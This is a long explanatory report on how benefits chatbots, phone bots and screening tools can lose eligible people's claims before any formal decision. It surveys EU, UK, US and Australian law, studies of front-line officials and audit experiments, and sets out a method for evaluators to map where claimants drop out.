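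"Evaluate" is wider than "decide". A chatbot that takes a user's pay and family size and tells her whether she is likely to qualify could count as evaluating eligibility, even if an official makes every formal decision. But classification depends on the provider's intended use, as described in its instructions, technical documents and promotional material. A provider that presents its chatbot as a guide to published information can argue that the chatbot isn't intended to evaluate eligibility. That argument is weak if the provider encourages users to type in their circumstances for a better answer.

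The next obstacle is Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. One way to qualify is to show that the system performs only a preparatory task. An agency may well say this of screening, because an official will later assess any claim that arrives. But people who never claim get no later assessment, so for them the screening was the last step. The agency's argument resembles the narrow reading that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA, which would have treated the score as merely preparatory to the bank's decision.

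A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is only preparatory. This exception to the exemption could matter more than the argument about preparation. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or health. Predicting from someone's income whether they qualify for a means-tested benefit seems to fit this definition, as does scoring a household's need for housing, provided the data relate to an identifiable person in both cases. An agency relying on the exemption should therefore have to explain why its tool does not profile people before anyone considers how preparatory the task is.

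Simple questionnaires may also fall outside the EU's AI Act, because its recitals exclude from the definition of AI any system that only carries out rules people wrote. The mother with childcare costs could therefore face a tool that neither the Act nor the British draft on automated decisions covers.

The main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them a few days before that date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which lists access to essential services among the fields affected.

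Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections contain the duties that would most help someone whom a tool had turned away. They require systems to keep logs automatically, public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system, and users of a system that assists in decisions to tell the people concerned. The Act's right to an explanation is in another chapter, but it applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it would not help the woman with the chatbot unless the chatbot's answer counted as a decision.

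Transparency duties generally did start on 2 August 2026. A benefits chatbot in the EU must now make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users cannot learn from this disclosure whether the chatbot's answer is reliable, or that they may apply regardless of it.

The Act gives existing systems longer to comply, and its original text gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030. It also instructs the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and is not high-risk, originally by February 2026. For a benefits agency, the most useful example would be a chatbot that predicts eligibility without taking a claim, because the wording of point 5(a) appears to cover it but the exemption for preparatory tasks may exclude it.

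### Whether any rule governs the advice itself

American law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but parts of it regulate what happens before a decision. In 2021 guidance, the US Department of Labor said that only merit-selected staff, meaning public employees whom a state hires and promotes on merit, may advise claimants about their eligibility for unemployment benefits. Contractors' staff may not. The department thus treated this advice as part of the government's own task rather than as preliminary clerical work.

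How this applies to software is less clear. A state could describe a chatbot as a tool of its own staff, like a leaflet. Claimants' advocates could reply that a vendor's system that tells people whether they qualify is doing work reserved for merit-selected employees. The advocates' reading fits the purpose better when the answer depends on the claimant's own facts. New Hampshire's work with Gemini on unemployment claims is easier to defend if the system collects facts without commenting on eligibility. Even on the advocates' reading, the guidance addresses state agencies and gives a misled claimant no obvious way to recover her money.

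Credit law has a more exact rule. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending, distinguishes an inquiry from an application because an applicant is entitled to notice of a refusal and the reasons for it. Under the regulator's official commentary, the lender's response, rather than the customer's wording, determines which one it is. A lender that explains its usual limits on debt has answered an inquiry. If it evaluates the customer's information, decides to turn her down and tells her so, it has treated the inquiry as an application and must send the notice.

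Suppose benefits law had the same rule. A page stating the income limit would still count as information. But if a chatbot asked the woman for her pay and number of children and then told her she did not qualify, the agency would have refused an application and would owe her written reasons. "Probably not" is a harder case, particularly if the chatbot adds that she may still apply, since a lender that said this would arguably not have turned anyone down. The rule would therefore give agencies a reason to end a negative estimate with an invitation to claim.

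An agency might instead make the chatbot refuse to discuss individual cases, which would harm eligible people by withholding correct answers along with wrong ones. But lenders face the same choice, and many still offer some form of prequalification. The rule is separate from Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants, which the CFPB narrowed in April 2026. That ban concerns discouragement on grounds such as race, sex or religion, so it never covered an ordinary mistake about income.

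Neither part of Regulation B applies to food assistance or housing lists. It is still useful to an evaluator as evidence that a legal system can define when advice becomes a refusal, even if no one has formally applied.

### Who bears the loss from wrong advice

If no rule turns the advice into a decision, the person misled can still try to hold the government to what it told her. In American law this argument is called estoppel, meaning that one party may not go back on a statement that another relied on. In 1974 a Social Security official wrongly told Hansen that she was ineligible, and she used estoppel to seek the benefits she had lost. A federal appeals court agreed with her, reasoning that she had met every substantive condition and lacked only a written application.

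The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Schweiker v. Hansen*. Congress had made a written application a condition of payment, and neither the official's mistake nor his failure to follow the agency's handbook allowed a court to waive it. The handbook had no legal force, so under this ruling a claimant cannot rely on internal instructions of this kind to recover a lost benefit. The same would presumably be true of an agency's internal rules for its chatbot.

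The court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). A retired navy welder on a disability pension asked how much he could earn without losing it, and federal employees gave him an out-of-date rule, partly in writing. He relied on it and lost six months of payments. The court held that wrong advice cannot entitle someone to Treasury money that no statute authorises. So a saved transcript would prove what the chatbot told the woman, but it would not give her a right to payment.

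Pintarich tried a similar argument in Australia. During his appeal, the judges asked whether he wished to rely on contract or estoppel. He applied to do so, but they refused, mainly because the tax office had had no chance to contest the relevant facts at trial. The case therefore leaves open whether a person can use contract or estoppel to enforce a computer-generated promise.

In the United States, therefore, the person misled bears the loss unless Congress has provided otherwise. It has done so in the 1989 rule on Social Security misinformation, which backdates the claim to the day the wrong information was given, or to the day the claimant first met all the conditions if that was later. The rule covers only misinformation given after December 1982, so it could not help Hansen, but it would supply the missing application in a later case with similar facts. It also covers Supplemental Security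 Income, which pays elderly or disabled people with low incomes, but not food assistance or Medicaid.

The rule's definition of misinformation suits chatbots well. Information counts if it was incorrect, misleading or incomplete in view of the facts that the person gave or that the employee should have known. An accurate answer about the income limit could still qualify if it left out the childcare deduction. The preferred evidence is a written record of the inquiry, which a saved transcript would supply. If Congress or the agency extended the rule from employees to official software, it would probably work better for chatbots than it has for conversations at a counter.

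The rules for SNAP food assistance address the problem earlier, when a household first contacts the office. The household has the right to file that day if it makes contact during office hours. The form needs only a name, an address and a signature, and the office must explain that no interview is necessary before filing. The office must also encourage people to file that day if they express interest in food assistance or mention worries that suggest they are short of food. The first month's benefit normally runs from the day of application, so a delay can cost the household money.

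A court applied such a rule in *Reynolds v. Giuliani*. In 1998 New York City began converting its welfare offices into "job centers". People seeking help brought evidence that staff had told them to return another day, given them false information about emergency aid or sent them away without a form. In January 1999 a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily stopped further conversions and required the city to let people apply for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance on their first visit. Preventing people from applying was itself the violation, so the plaintiffs did not need a formal refusal. In 2007 an appeals court overturned the part of the final order that made state officials answerable for supervising the city.

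The Missouri call-centre ruling, *Holmes v. Knodell*, concerned people who had managed to apply. *Reynolds* is closer to the woman's situation, but the SNAP rules refer to contact with an office in person or by telephone. A phone bot that answers the office's number may well be covered, so it should tell a caller who says she has no food about her right to file. A website that predicts eligibility may not be covered, which matters for the system Florida plans. An agency could avoid the uncertainty by letting users submit a name, address and signature before the tool gives any prediction.

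### What each regime catches and misses

| Regime | Catches | Misses or leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Scores that officials or other third parties follow in almost all cases | Answers on which only the applicant acts; tools that use no personal data |
| UK: 2025 Act and draft ICO guidance | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, including some triage | Tools that only apply a fixed rule; advice whose effect on the person is hard to show |
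| Australia: Pintarich | Conclusions that an official reaches and communicates | Most chatbot answers, unless a statute makes the output a decision |
| EU: AI Act, Annex III point 5(a) | AI that evaluates eligibility for essential benefits, from 2 December 2027 | Rule-based questionnaires; tools that qualify as preparatory and do not profile |
| US: 2021 Labor Department guidance | Unemployment agencies that hand eligibility advice to contractors' staff | Other benefits; unclear for software; no obvious individual remedy |
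| US: Regulation B | Lenders that assess an inquirer and turn her down | All public benefits |
| US: Social Security misinformation rule | Claims lost through an employee's provable mistake | Probably chatbots; SNAP and Medicaid |
| US: SNAP right to file | Offices that delay or prevent an application at first contact | Possibly websites that screen people before they contact an office |

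## How front-line officials turn people away without refusing them

In *Reynolds v. Giuliani*, New York welfare staff kept people from applying, and they did it without software. Advisory systems take over work from officials, some of whom also turn people away. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often officials do this before concluding that a machine does it more or less often.

### Why officials ration help

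The standard explanation comes from Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist whose 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* gave the subject its name. He wrote about schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies, whose workers have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. These workers have too little time for everyone who needs them. Their goals are also vague and often conflict. For example, a welfare officer is supposed to both help the poor and guard public money. Managers cannot easily measure whether a conversation went well, so they tend to count how many people the office deals with.

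An official could be flexible with almost any one person, but not with everyone in the waiting room. Officials therefore adopt routines to get through the day, and those routines in effect become the policy.

In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of the book, Lipsky describes how the routines hold down demand. A free service has no price to limit demand, so other burdens, such as waiting or humiliating questions, limit it instead. One New York welfare office closed its doors at noon to avoid admitting more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process that day. The city also cut acceptance rates for new welfare cases at seven centres by 17% by tightening the application process. This involved closer scrutiny, but the extra documents and questions were also a burden in themselves. In Boston, housing inspectors could drop a complaint after finding nobody at home three times, which gave them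 a reason not to arrive on time.

Offices also ration services by limiting what they tell people. In a survey of Detroit residents, just over 1% said they needed a lawyer for a family matter. Yet about 40% of the clients of legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come about a family problem. Lipsky argues that people recognise a need once an institution signals that it can help with it. If so, a small number of inquiries is poor evidence that few people need a programme.

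Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and Lipsky is cautious in interpreting some of it. At one legal services programme, about 40% of eligible clients who got an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some clients' problems may have gone away in the meantime, and other clients may have taken the delay as a sign that nobody would help.

Lipsky concludes that most agencies have little to gain from being more responsive. While resources are fixed, the next person in the queue replaces anyone they deter, and any extra demand they encourage makes them ration more at another point. On this view, a chatbot that makes it easier to ask about a benefit would lengthen the wait for an interview.

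That is probably right for a housing list with 40 flats, but less clearly so for food assistance, where spending can rise with the number of eligible claimants and the immediate shortage is staff time. Daw and colleagues modelled that shortage for Missouri's call centre, where callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Many rang again because they had nowhere else to go, so the backlog generated more calls. Missouri estimated that it needed more than 400 people for calls alone, but it had 200 to 300 for all the centre's tasks. According to the model, the state could achieve the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also changed its procedures, for instance by shortening calls or requiring recipients to renew their claims less often. Software could help in the same way if it reduced the work staff had to do, but not if it sent them more people with half-answered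 questions.

### When routines shrink a programme

In a 1984 article, Lipsky described "bureaucratic disentitlement". A government can reduce what people receive through obscure administrative actions, or by failing to act, while the law still promises them the same benefits. According to the American lawyer Gary Blasi, this was politically attractive because people who could not openly cut aid to poor children could get the same result through procedures that looked neutral. Many of these procedures were called "quality control".

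Daw and colleagues point out that formal quality control for SNAP still concentrates on payment errors in household case files and does not measure how many eligible households fail to complete an application. The statistics may therefore capture a payment to someone ineligible, but they will miss an eligible person whom an official discouraged. Officials can respond to that difference without being hostile to claimants.

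Brodkin and Majmundar (2010) gave the result a more exact name in *Administrative Exclusion*, using the title term for non-participation caused by the organisation rather than by people's preferences or ineligibility. Administrative exclusion is one part of non-take-up, but it is wider than de facto gatekeeping because it includes people who applied and were denied on procedural grounds.

*Accessing the Safety Net* (2005), a report by Evelyn Brodkin, Carolyn Fuqua and Elaine Waxman for the Legal Assistance Foundation of Metropolitan Chicago, analysed a year of calls to a free advice line for signs that people were being turned away without a formal refusal. One case concerned a couple given the name Raymond, factory workers with three children, who went to their local office to apply for food stamps and Medicaid. Staff told them they could not have food stamps because Mrs Raymond had left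 her job over childcare, although the rules allowed a parent to do this to look after a child under six. The Raymonds did not challenge the mistake, but they tried again the next month. If they had given up after the first visit, the office might have had no refusal to count. They received their full food stamps nine months after that visit, having dealt with at least five caseworkers and had a professional advocate make calls for them.

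The calls came from August 2000 to July 2001, when the number of families receiving cash welfare in the county fell by about 15%. Brodkin and her co-authors asked whether the offices whose caseloads fell most also drew the most complaints. At the Humboldt Park office, the caseload fell by 58%, and calls about cash welfare equaled 4.8% of its average caseload. At Woodlawn, the figures were 12% and 1.2%. Across 23 offices, after controlling for office size, each additional percentage point of caseload decline was associated with an increase of about a tenth of a point in an office's share of calls. Adding the decline to the statistical model raised the share of the variation it explained from 21% to 35%.

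This is consistent with some offices cutting their caseloads by making benefits hard to get, but it does not prove it. An office that closes many cases will attract more complaints even if every closure is correct. People in some districts may also have been more likely to know about the advice line, although controlling for broad location hardly changed the result. On the other hand, people who believed it when they were wrongly told they did not qualify, and went home, would not have called the line. *Bringing the Organization Back In* (Broughton, 2010) draws on interviews and fieldwork in Illinois welfare offices and traces gatekeeping to incentives that rewarded smaller caseloads. It finds that such practices significantly slowed entry to welfare and sped up exits in the first three years of the state's reform.

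### What happens when researchers pose as claimants

Official files omit people who are turned away before anyone records their case, so the best way to study how they are treated is to send people posing as applicants. Dobie, Sanders and Teixeira (2014) did this for Crisis, a British homelessness charity, in *Turned Away*. Eight people who had themselves been homeless made 87 visits to 16 English councils, each playing one of four characters: a rough sleeper who had lost their job, a person with a learning disability who had just lost the relative they depended on, a 19-year-old whose parents had told them to leave, and a person fleeing domestic violence. None of the characters had anywhere to sleep that night. Crisis had warned the councils to expect such visits within the month, which probably led them to treat the visitors better.

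In 37 visits, staff arranged somewhere for the person to stay. In the other 50 they gave inadequate help, but that does not mean they wrongly turned away someone entitled to housing each time, because English councils then had to house only people in "priority need", which excluded most single adults. The more important figure is the 29 visits in which staff neither fully assessed the person nor let them apply, because staff could not properly know someone's priority before making inquiries. The law set a low bar for starting those inquiries. *No Surprises*, by Arden and Cullen, explains that a council had to inquire once it had reason to believe that a person "may be" homeless.

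The 29 visits that did not lead to an assessment were all among the 46 made in London. Outside London, all 41 visits led to one. Pressure on housing in the capital must be part of the reason, but one London borough consistently assessed its visitors, so the others probably had some choice.

Some staff demanded proof of every address over the past five years. Others told the woman fleeing violence that they could not help because she had no children, although the violence could have given her priority. Often staff recorded no personal details, so a real applicant would have been missing from the homelessness statistics.

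The study's results can't be used to estimate a national rate, because Crisis chose councils with many applicants. The study also used few actors for each part. Councils never judged the man playing the character with a learning disability to be in priority need, but they accepted the woman playing the same character more often than any other actor. This difference could reflect bias or the two actors' performances.

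Parliament later strengthened councils' duties through the Homelessness Reduction Act, which took effect in 2018. Bob Blackman, the MP who introduced it, said in a statement published by Crisis that too many people, especially single people, had been leaving councils with no help. Later Crisis research still found that councils turned away one in six people, according to Inside Housing's *Councils turning away one in six homeless people despite 2018 act*. The two studies are too different to show how much the law achieved.

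Email experiments cost less than studies with actors and are more consistent, because researchers can send the same message under different names. White, Nathan and Faller (2014), in *What Do I Need to Vote?*, emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 US states before the 2012 election. Each official received a short question from an invented voter with a randomly assigned Latino or non-Latino white name. Some voters asked whether they needed identification, and the rest asked a different question for comparison.

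More than 5,300 officials replied. On the identification question, Latino names were about five percentage points less likely to get an answer, and the answers they did get were less likely to be accurate. Because chance determined which name each official saw, the name must have caused the difference. White and colleagues think real Latino voters may fare worse, since an email takes little effort to answer and doesn't reveal the sender's accent or class. They found no bias in places covered by two sections of the Voting Rights Act intended to protect minority voters. Those places differ from others in many ways, but the finding suggests that outside supervision can restrain officials.

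Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos found a similar pattern when they emailed sheriffs' offices, school districts, libraries and other local services. Messages signed with distinctively African American names got fewer and less cordial replies, according to IZA, a German institute for labour economics. White and colleagues also cite a 2013 audit of welfare offices by Ernst and others, in which a white applicant received better information.

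All these tests reached an office or an inbox, but many claimants telephone, and their first difficulty is getting through. Dube, Mullainathan and Pope (2021), in *A Note on the Level of Customer Support by State Governments*, describe 2,000 calls to US state offices that handle benefits such as unemployment insurance, Medicaid and SNAP. Callers reached a person who could help with a question about an application less than 20% of the time in New Jersey and Georgia, and more than 80% of the time in New Hampshire and Wisconsin. So there is no single human standard for judging a chatbot, even within one country.

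### What changes when software takes over

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis published the classic account of this change in 2002. They distinguished three stages of automation in large agencies that make routine decisions, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. The last column of the table shows how each stage applies to the woman who asked about help with food costs.

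| Stage | What officials do | Who has the discretion | What happens to her inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Meet people and judge their cases | The official | A caseworker asks about her costs, or tells her not to bother |
| Screen-level | Enter facts into a program that structures the decision | The official, within limits the program sets | A clerk types in her pay and reads out the result |
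| System-level | Build and maintain the system, and help people use it | Designers and the specialists who turn law into code | The chatbot answers, and no caseworker hears of her |

The last stage still involves discretion. Someone has to decide what "income" includes and which exceptions to ask about, but they decide once, for everybody, before anyone applies. Bovens and Zouridis thought this could make treatment more equal, though they also worried that unelected designers were in effect making law and that rigid rules would be unfair to people with unusual cases.

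Their examples were formal decisions, but an eligibility chatbot automates the conversation at the counter, which was always the least documented part of the process.

Later researchers call the use of software to influence or replace officials' judgement "digital discretion". In a 2018 review of 44 articles, Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen concluded that it can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones, such as an official's attention to the individual. The extent of these effects depends partly on policymakers' choices and on how professionalised the officials are.

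Crisis's visitors found an early version of this at a London council that had replaced the first conversation with an online questionnaire. A man playing a rough sleeper filled it in, and it classified him as neither homeless nor likely to become so within 28 days. A member of staff told him that nobody could change his answers after he had submitted them, and he left with an appointment a month away. The error may have come from his reading of a question or from the questionnaire's logic, but the member of staff, who was speaking to him in person, did not correct it.

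In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the help that caseworkers gave, and the new system began to reach counties in late 2007, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. IBM processed applications remotely for two-thirds of the counties. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* estimates, from records on nearly three million recipients, that a year after automation enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid. The differences between programmes came largely from how burdensome each made it to renew a claim, and enrolment fell more in poorer counties.

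Indiana's experience is strong evidence that a state can lose many recipients by changing how it gives help, without changing who is eligible. It is weaker evidence about the effects of software alone, because the state changed its technology and staffing together. Adding a chatbot may have different effects in an office that keeps its caseworkers than in one that replaces them.

### Weighing the official against the machine

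Software has a clear advantage over an official when the problem is the official's prejudice. If a questionnaire never asks for a name, people with Latino names can't get fewer replies because of it. The advantage is less certain with a language model, because it responds to how people write and so may respond to their schooling or first language. Only testing the model's answers can show whether it does.

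Some people would also rather tell a machine than a person that they are short of money. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP and had at least one rejection, and let them try an assistant built on a language model and the programme's policy manual. Some had found caseworkers encouraging, while others had met caseworkers who made them feel like criminals. Participants expected to speak more freely to the assistant because they would feel less watched. The researchers also warn that people may trust such a system more than it deserves, and a person who does so is less likely to check a wrong finding that they are ineligible. The ten were recruited on Reddit, and nine had a bachelor's or professional degree, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who struggle with computers.

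Availability may matter more than either. Suppose 100 eligible people each ask one question, by telephone or through a chatbot. Assume officials are right 95% of the time and the chatbot 90%, every error is a mistaken "no" that ends the claim, and half of those who can't get through give up. These numbers are invented, except for the shares of calls answered, which are rounded from Dube and colleagues.

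| Service | Right answer | Wrong negative | No answer | Claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 20% of calls answered | 19 | 1 | 80 | 41 |
| Telephone, 80% of calls answered | 76 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Chatbot | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The chatbot is less accurate than the officials but still loses the fewest claims. It loses far fewer than the worse telephone service and slightly fewer than the better one, though that small lead would disappear if the chatbot's accuracy fell to 85%, when it would lose 15 claims. An agency that quotes only its chatbot's accuracy therefore leaves out half of the comparison, as does a critic who compares the chatbot with a caseworker most callers never reach.

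The calculation covers only one attempt per person, but a second attempt is worth more with people than with software. If two officials each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, someone who asks both has a 1% chance of hearing the wrong answer twice. With a rule-based tool that has the same error rate, the chance stays at 10%, because entering the same facts again produces the same answer. For real officials the chance is somewhere in between, because colleagues pick up one another's mistakes. When the Raymonds' advocate rang the welfare office three months after their first visit, the caseworker gave her the same wrong rule about leaving a job.

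Once someone finds a shared error, an agency can fix it more easily than it can change officials' habits. Correcting a questionnaire can take an afternoon, while training and supervising thousands of officials to work differently may take years. But a shared error won't necessarily be found quickly. A claimant or an advocate can argue with an official, and the Chicago advocates often got a case reopened by phoning until they reached a supervisor. A chatbot may accept a correction within a conversation and still give the next person the same wrong answer.

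Officials also use their discretion to do more than they have to. At one council in the north of England, an adviser spent about an hour and a quarter with a woman posing as a rough sleeper. The adviser did not consider her a priority, but rang round the hostels anyway in case one had a bed. A system that only answers questions could only have told her the rule. Whether an agency loses this kind of help depends on how it uses the staff time the software frees.

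The designers who now hold much of the discretion are in one respect easier to supervise than officials, because there are fewer of them and their choices are written down. But they seldom meet the people affected. A caseworker who sees many parents with high childcare costs may notice that a simple income limit is turning them away. The designer who left childcare out of the questionnaire won't notice this unless the agency looks for parents who gave up when their result was "probably not".

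## Mapping the points where claims are lost

A parent who gives up after being told she is "probably not" eligible never files a claim, so an agency has to count people instead of claims to find her. An evaluator can do this by mapping every route from first contact to formal decision and recording what happens to people at each point.

### Drawing the map

The evaluator can start with the places where people ask for help, such as the chatbot, the telephone line and the local office. From each one, the evaluator can list every way out and follow it until it reaches a formal decision or a dead end. A route may also lead back to a point already on the map, and a person can go round such a loop for weeks without anyone refusing them. The agency's process chart is useful, but it shows the route the designers intended, so the evaluator should also ring the number, try the chatbot and visit an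 office.

The next step is to count, over a period such as a month, how many people at each point enter, go on to the next stage, go elsewhere on the system's advice, leave, and come back later. Everyone who enters must go on, go elsewhere, leave or still be waiting, so those four groups should add up to the number who entered. Counting people rather than calls avoids treating someone who rings ten times as ten people in need of help. Counting transfers at both ends shows how many people never arrive.

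The figures in this example are invented.

| Point | Enter | Go on | Go elsewhere | Leave | Return within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1,000 | 500 to the form | 200 to the phone line | 300 | 50 |
| Phone line | 200 | 50 to the form | 0 | 150 | 40 |
| Form | 550 | 400 file a claim | 0 | 150 | 10 |

Of the 200 people whom the chatbot sends to the phone line, 80 never ring and 70 ring without getting through. The agency's usual statistics begin with the 400 claims. If it approves 340 of them, it can report an approval rate of 85%, although 600 people left before claiming and 500 of those did not come back. The map cannot show how many of the 500 were eligible, but it shows that the phone line is the first place to look, because three-quarters of the people sent there never get through.

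This kind of count is still possible when the tool is anonymous. The tool can give each session a random code and include it in the link to the form, so that the agency can match an answer to a claim without identifying the person.

People drop out for different reasons, and each reason needs its own count.

| How the claim is lost | What to count |
|---|---|
| A wrong "no" | People who leave after a negative answer, grouped by the facts they gave |
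| A question never asked | People who qualify for an addition or exemption, according to other records, and do not get it |
| A form that cannot accept a lawful claim | Attempts that stop at an error message or a compulsory field |
| Transfer to a service that cannot help | People sent, people who arrive, and people whom the second service helps |
| A bot that blocks the way to a person | Callers who ask for a person, and how many reach one |
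| A low priority score | People still waiting after a year, by score |
| A queue nobody can get through | Different people turned away who never get through before their deadline |

### Losses in the questions and the form

The most direct way to lose a claim is to tell an eligible person that they don't qualify. A Social Security official did this to Hansen in conversation, and the Pennsylvania screening site that Escher and Banovic tested could do it too. On the map, a wrong "no" looks the same as a correct one because both users leave at the same point. Counting lost claims therefore requires a record of the facts users gave, so that someone can check them against the rules.

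People can also miss out on money because a claim process leaves out a relevant question. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and most people claim it online. Private tenants under 35 normally get help only with the cost of a room in shared housing, but some are entitled to the higher rate for a one-bedroom home, including people who have spent at least three months in homeless accommodation while receiving certain support. Some claimants can also have their claim backdated by up to a month, for instance because a disability delayed them. Child Poverty Action Group's *Digital universal credit system breaches principles of law* reports that the online claim process has no questions about any of the under-35 exceptions or about when the claimant wants the claim to start, so claimants have to know the rules and raise them themselves.

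These claimants have filed a claim and will get a decision, so they are better off than the woman who closed the chatbot. But the decision won't mention a rule that nobody considered, so they may see no reason to appeal.

In other cases, the form does not accept claims that the law allows. People about to leave prison, and young people about to leave local authority care at 18, may claim Universal Credit up to a month early, while they still have staff to help them. According to the charity, the digital system does not accept these advance claims. One adviser explained that young people often do not want to spend the morning of their eighteenth birthday on a benefit claim, and may not return to their social worker for two or three weeks, or longer. Sophie Howes, the charity's head of policy and research, has also described people who met the legal conditions but struggled to claim online,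 such as those without a national insurance number.

The mismatch can continue after the claim is submitted. The system could not verify the children in a family one at a time, so a missing document for one child stopped the payments for all of them. In one case, a mother of four had recorded the wrong rate of disability benefit for one child. The mistake did not affect how much Universal Credit she was owed, but she missed the message asking her to correct it because English is not her first language. She lost around £1,500 a month for three months, until a welfare adviser resolved the case.

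Child Poverty Action Group's *Universal credit and access to justice* (2021) drew on cases from advisers, 33 interviews with claimants and 14 with advisers. This is good evidence that these faults exist, but it can't show how common they are, because people usually go to an adviser when something has gone wrong. The charity also acknowledged that the Department for Work and Pensions had fixed some problems, while others that seemed to need bigger changes to the computer system remained.

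The losses before a claim could be large. In the year to February 2023, about a third of 2.9 million registrations for Universal Credit never became claims. The charity thinks the form may explain some of these drop-outs. Others may come from people who found work, registered twice or realised they did not qualify. The department had published nothing to explain the drop-out rate. Recording the last page each person reached would be a low-cost first step towards explaining it.

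Child Poverty Action Group's *Computer says 'no!'* examines a later point on the map, where the department explains payment decisions and tells claimants that they can challenge them. A poor explanation can end a claim that would have succeeded on appeal, so the map should continue past the decision if the evaluator has time.

### Losses between services

A claim can be lost during a transfer through misrouting, as on the Pennsylvania site, or because the person never reaches the second service. Phone bots add another risk, because the caller may be unable to get out of the conversation.

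John McGing, a former Social Security employee in Maryland, called the agency on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments, which the government can later demand back. He told KFF Health News that an AI phone bot took the call and kept giving stock answers to general questions, and that pressing a key did nothing. He reached a person only when the bot seemed to malfunction. McGing knew the agency and knew that his question needed a person, but a caller who knew less might have taken a stock answer as the reply to their question and hung up.

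Neither outcome would show up in the agency's main telephone statistic, the average speed of answer, which Daw and colleagues define as the waiting time of callers who do not abandon the call. *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, a December 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, examined whether the agency's figures were accurate. The radio station KFGO reported that the agency counted people who chose a callback as having waited zero minutes, although the callback took an average of one hour and 51 minutes to come. The published average wait was 15.9 minutes, while people who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average.

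Those numbers imply that about 27% of the callers stayed on the line, since 27% of 59 is 15.9. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, also reported that about three-quarters of callers wait for a callback. Counting the full wait for each callback brings the average wait to about 97 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold, but a person may miss the call.

The agency responded to the audit with a press release, Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), which emphasised the finding that its published figures were accurate. The figures were accurate for what they measured, but according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the agency and its commissioner used "average speed of answer" and "wait time" interchangeably.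 An evaluator should ask how every figure is defined, and how many callers asked for a person and did not reach one. Outsiders can get a rough answer by calling the agency themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office made hourly calls, and only half of them connected to a person.

### Losses in a ranking

Many American homelessness services have ranked people with a short questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, or Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released it in 2013. It gives points for circumstances such as a long time without a home, emergency hospital visits and drug use. The second version for single adults has a maximum score of 17. The scoring guide recommends an assessment for permanent housing with support for people who score 8 or above, an assessment for shorter-term help with rent for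 those who score 4 to 7, and no housing intervention for those who score 3 or below.

A person who scores 3 has answered intimate questions and may hear nothing more. The same may happen to a person who scores 9, because the real cut-off depends on how many homes are available, as it did on the list for 40 flats. If a city has only enough homes for people who score 13 or more, the cut-off is 13, whatever the guide recommends. An evaluator can find the cut-off by looking up the lowest score that led to a home in the past year.

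The questionnaire also relies on people's answers to an interviewer they may never have met. Someone who denies using drugs, out of shame or fear of the police, lowers their own score. OrgCode began to withdraw the tool at the end of 2020, though some communities kept using it. Any replacement that ranks people for scarce homes will also have a cut-off, so the same count applies to it.

### Missouri's interview line

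The fullest public record of a phone queue causing claims to be refused comes from Missouri. Applicants for SNAP food assistance there must complete an interview. The state had federal permission not to schedule appointments, and instead wrote to applicants telling them to ring its call centre within five days. If 30 days passed without an interview, a computer refused the application, however often the applicant had tried to call.

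*Holmes v. Knodell*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri on 9 May 2024, describes how the telephone system turned people away. Once the queue reached a set length, the software estimated the next caller's wait and added two hours. If the total ran past closing time, it played a recording and ended the call. The centre closed at six, so someone who called at two with an estimated wait of just over two hours could not join the queue. In the first half of 2023, the centre routinely began turning callers away by two. In July, it turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line, and callers who got into the queue waited more than 50 minutes on average.

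Early in 2023 the department changed the recording, which had told callers to try again later, to list other options instead. It also relabeled these calls from "deflected" to "redirected". The new label would be fair if the other options led to an interview, but for the people who sued, they mostly did not.

| Route | What applicants met |
|---|---|
| Interview line | When it was full, a recording that suggested online chat, the website or a local office |
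| Online chat | A way to book an appointment, but it sent Denise Davis back to the call centre both times she tried to be interviewed |
| Local office, by telephone | An automatic transfer of Davis's call to the call centre |
| Local office, in person | Staff who told Mary Holmes that they were not doing interviews and that she should wait for a call |
| Call from the department | One attempt for most applicants, with time on hold if every worker was busy |
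| Telephone appointment | Fifteen slots an hour for the whole state, shared with other business |

Even if the slots had covered all twelve hours the centre was open, there would have been only 180 a day. The department's call list usually held 1,300 to 2,500 applicants. An applicant who answered and pressed the key for "no time now" never went back on the list.

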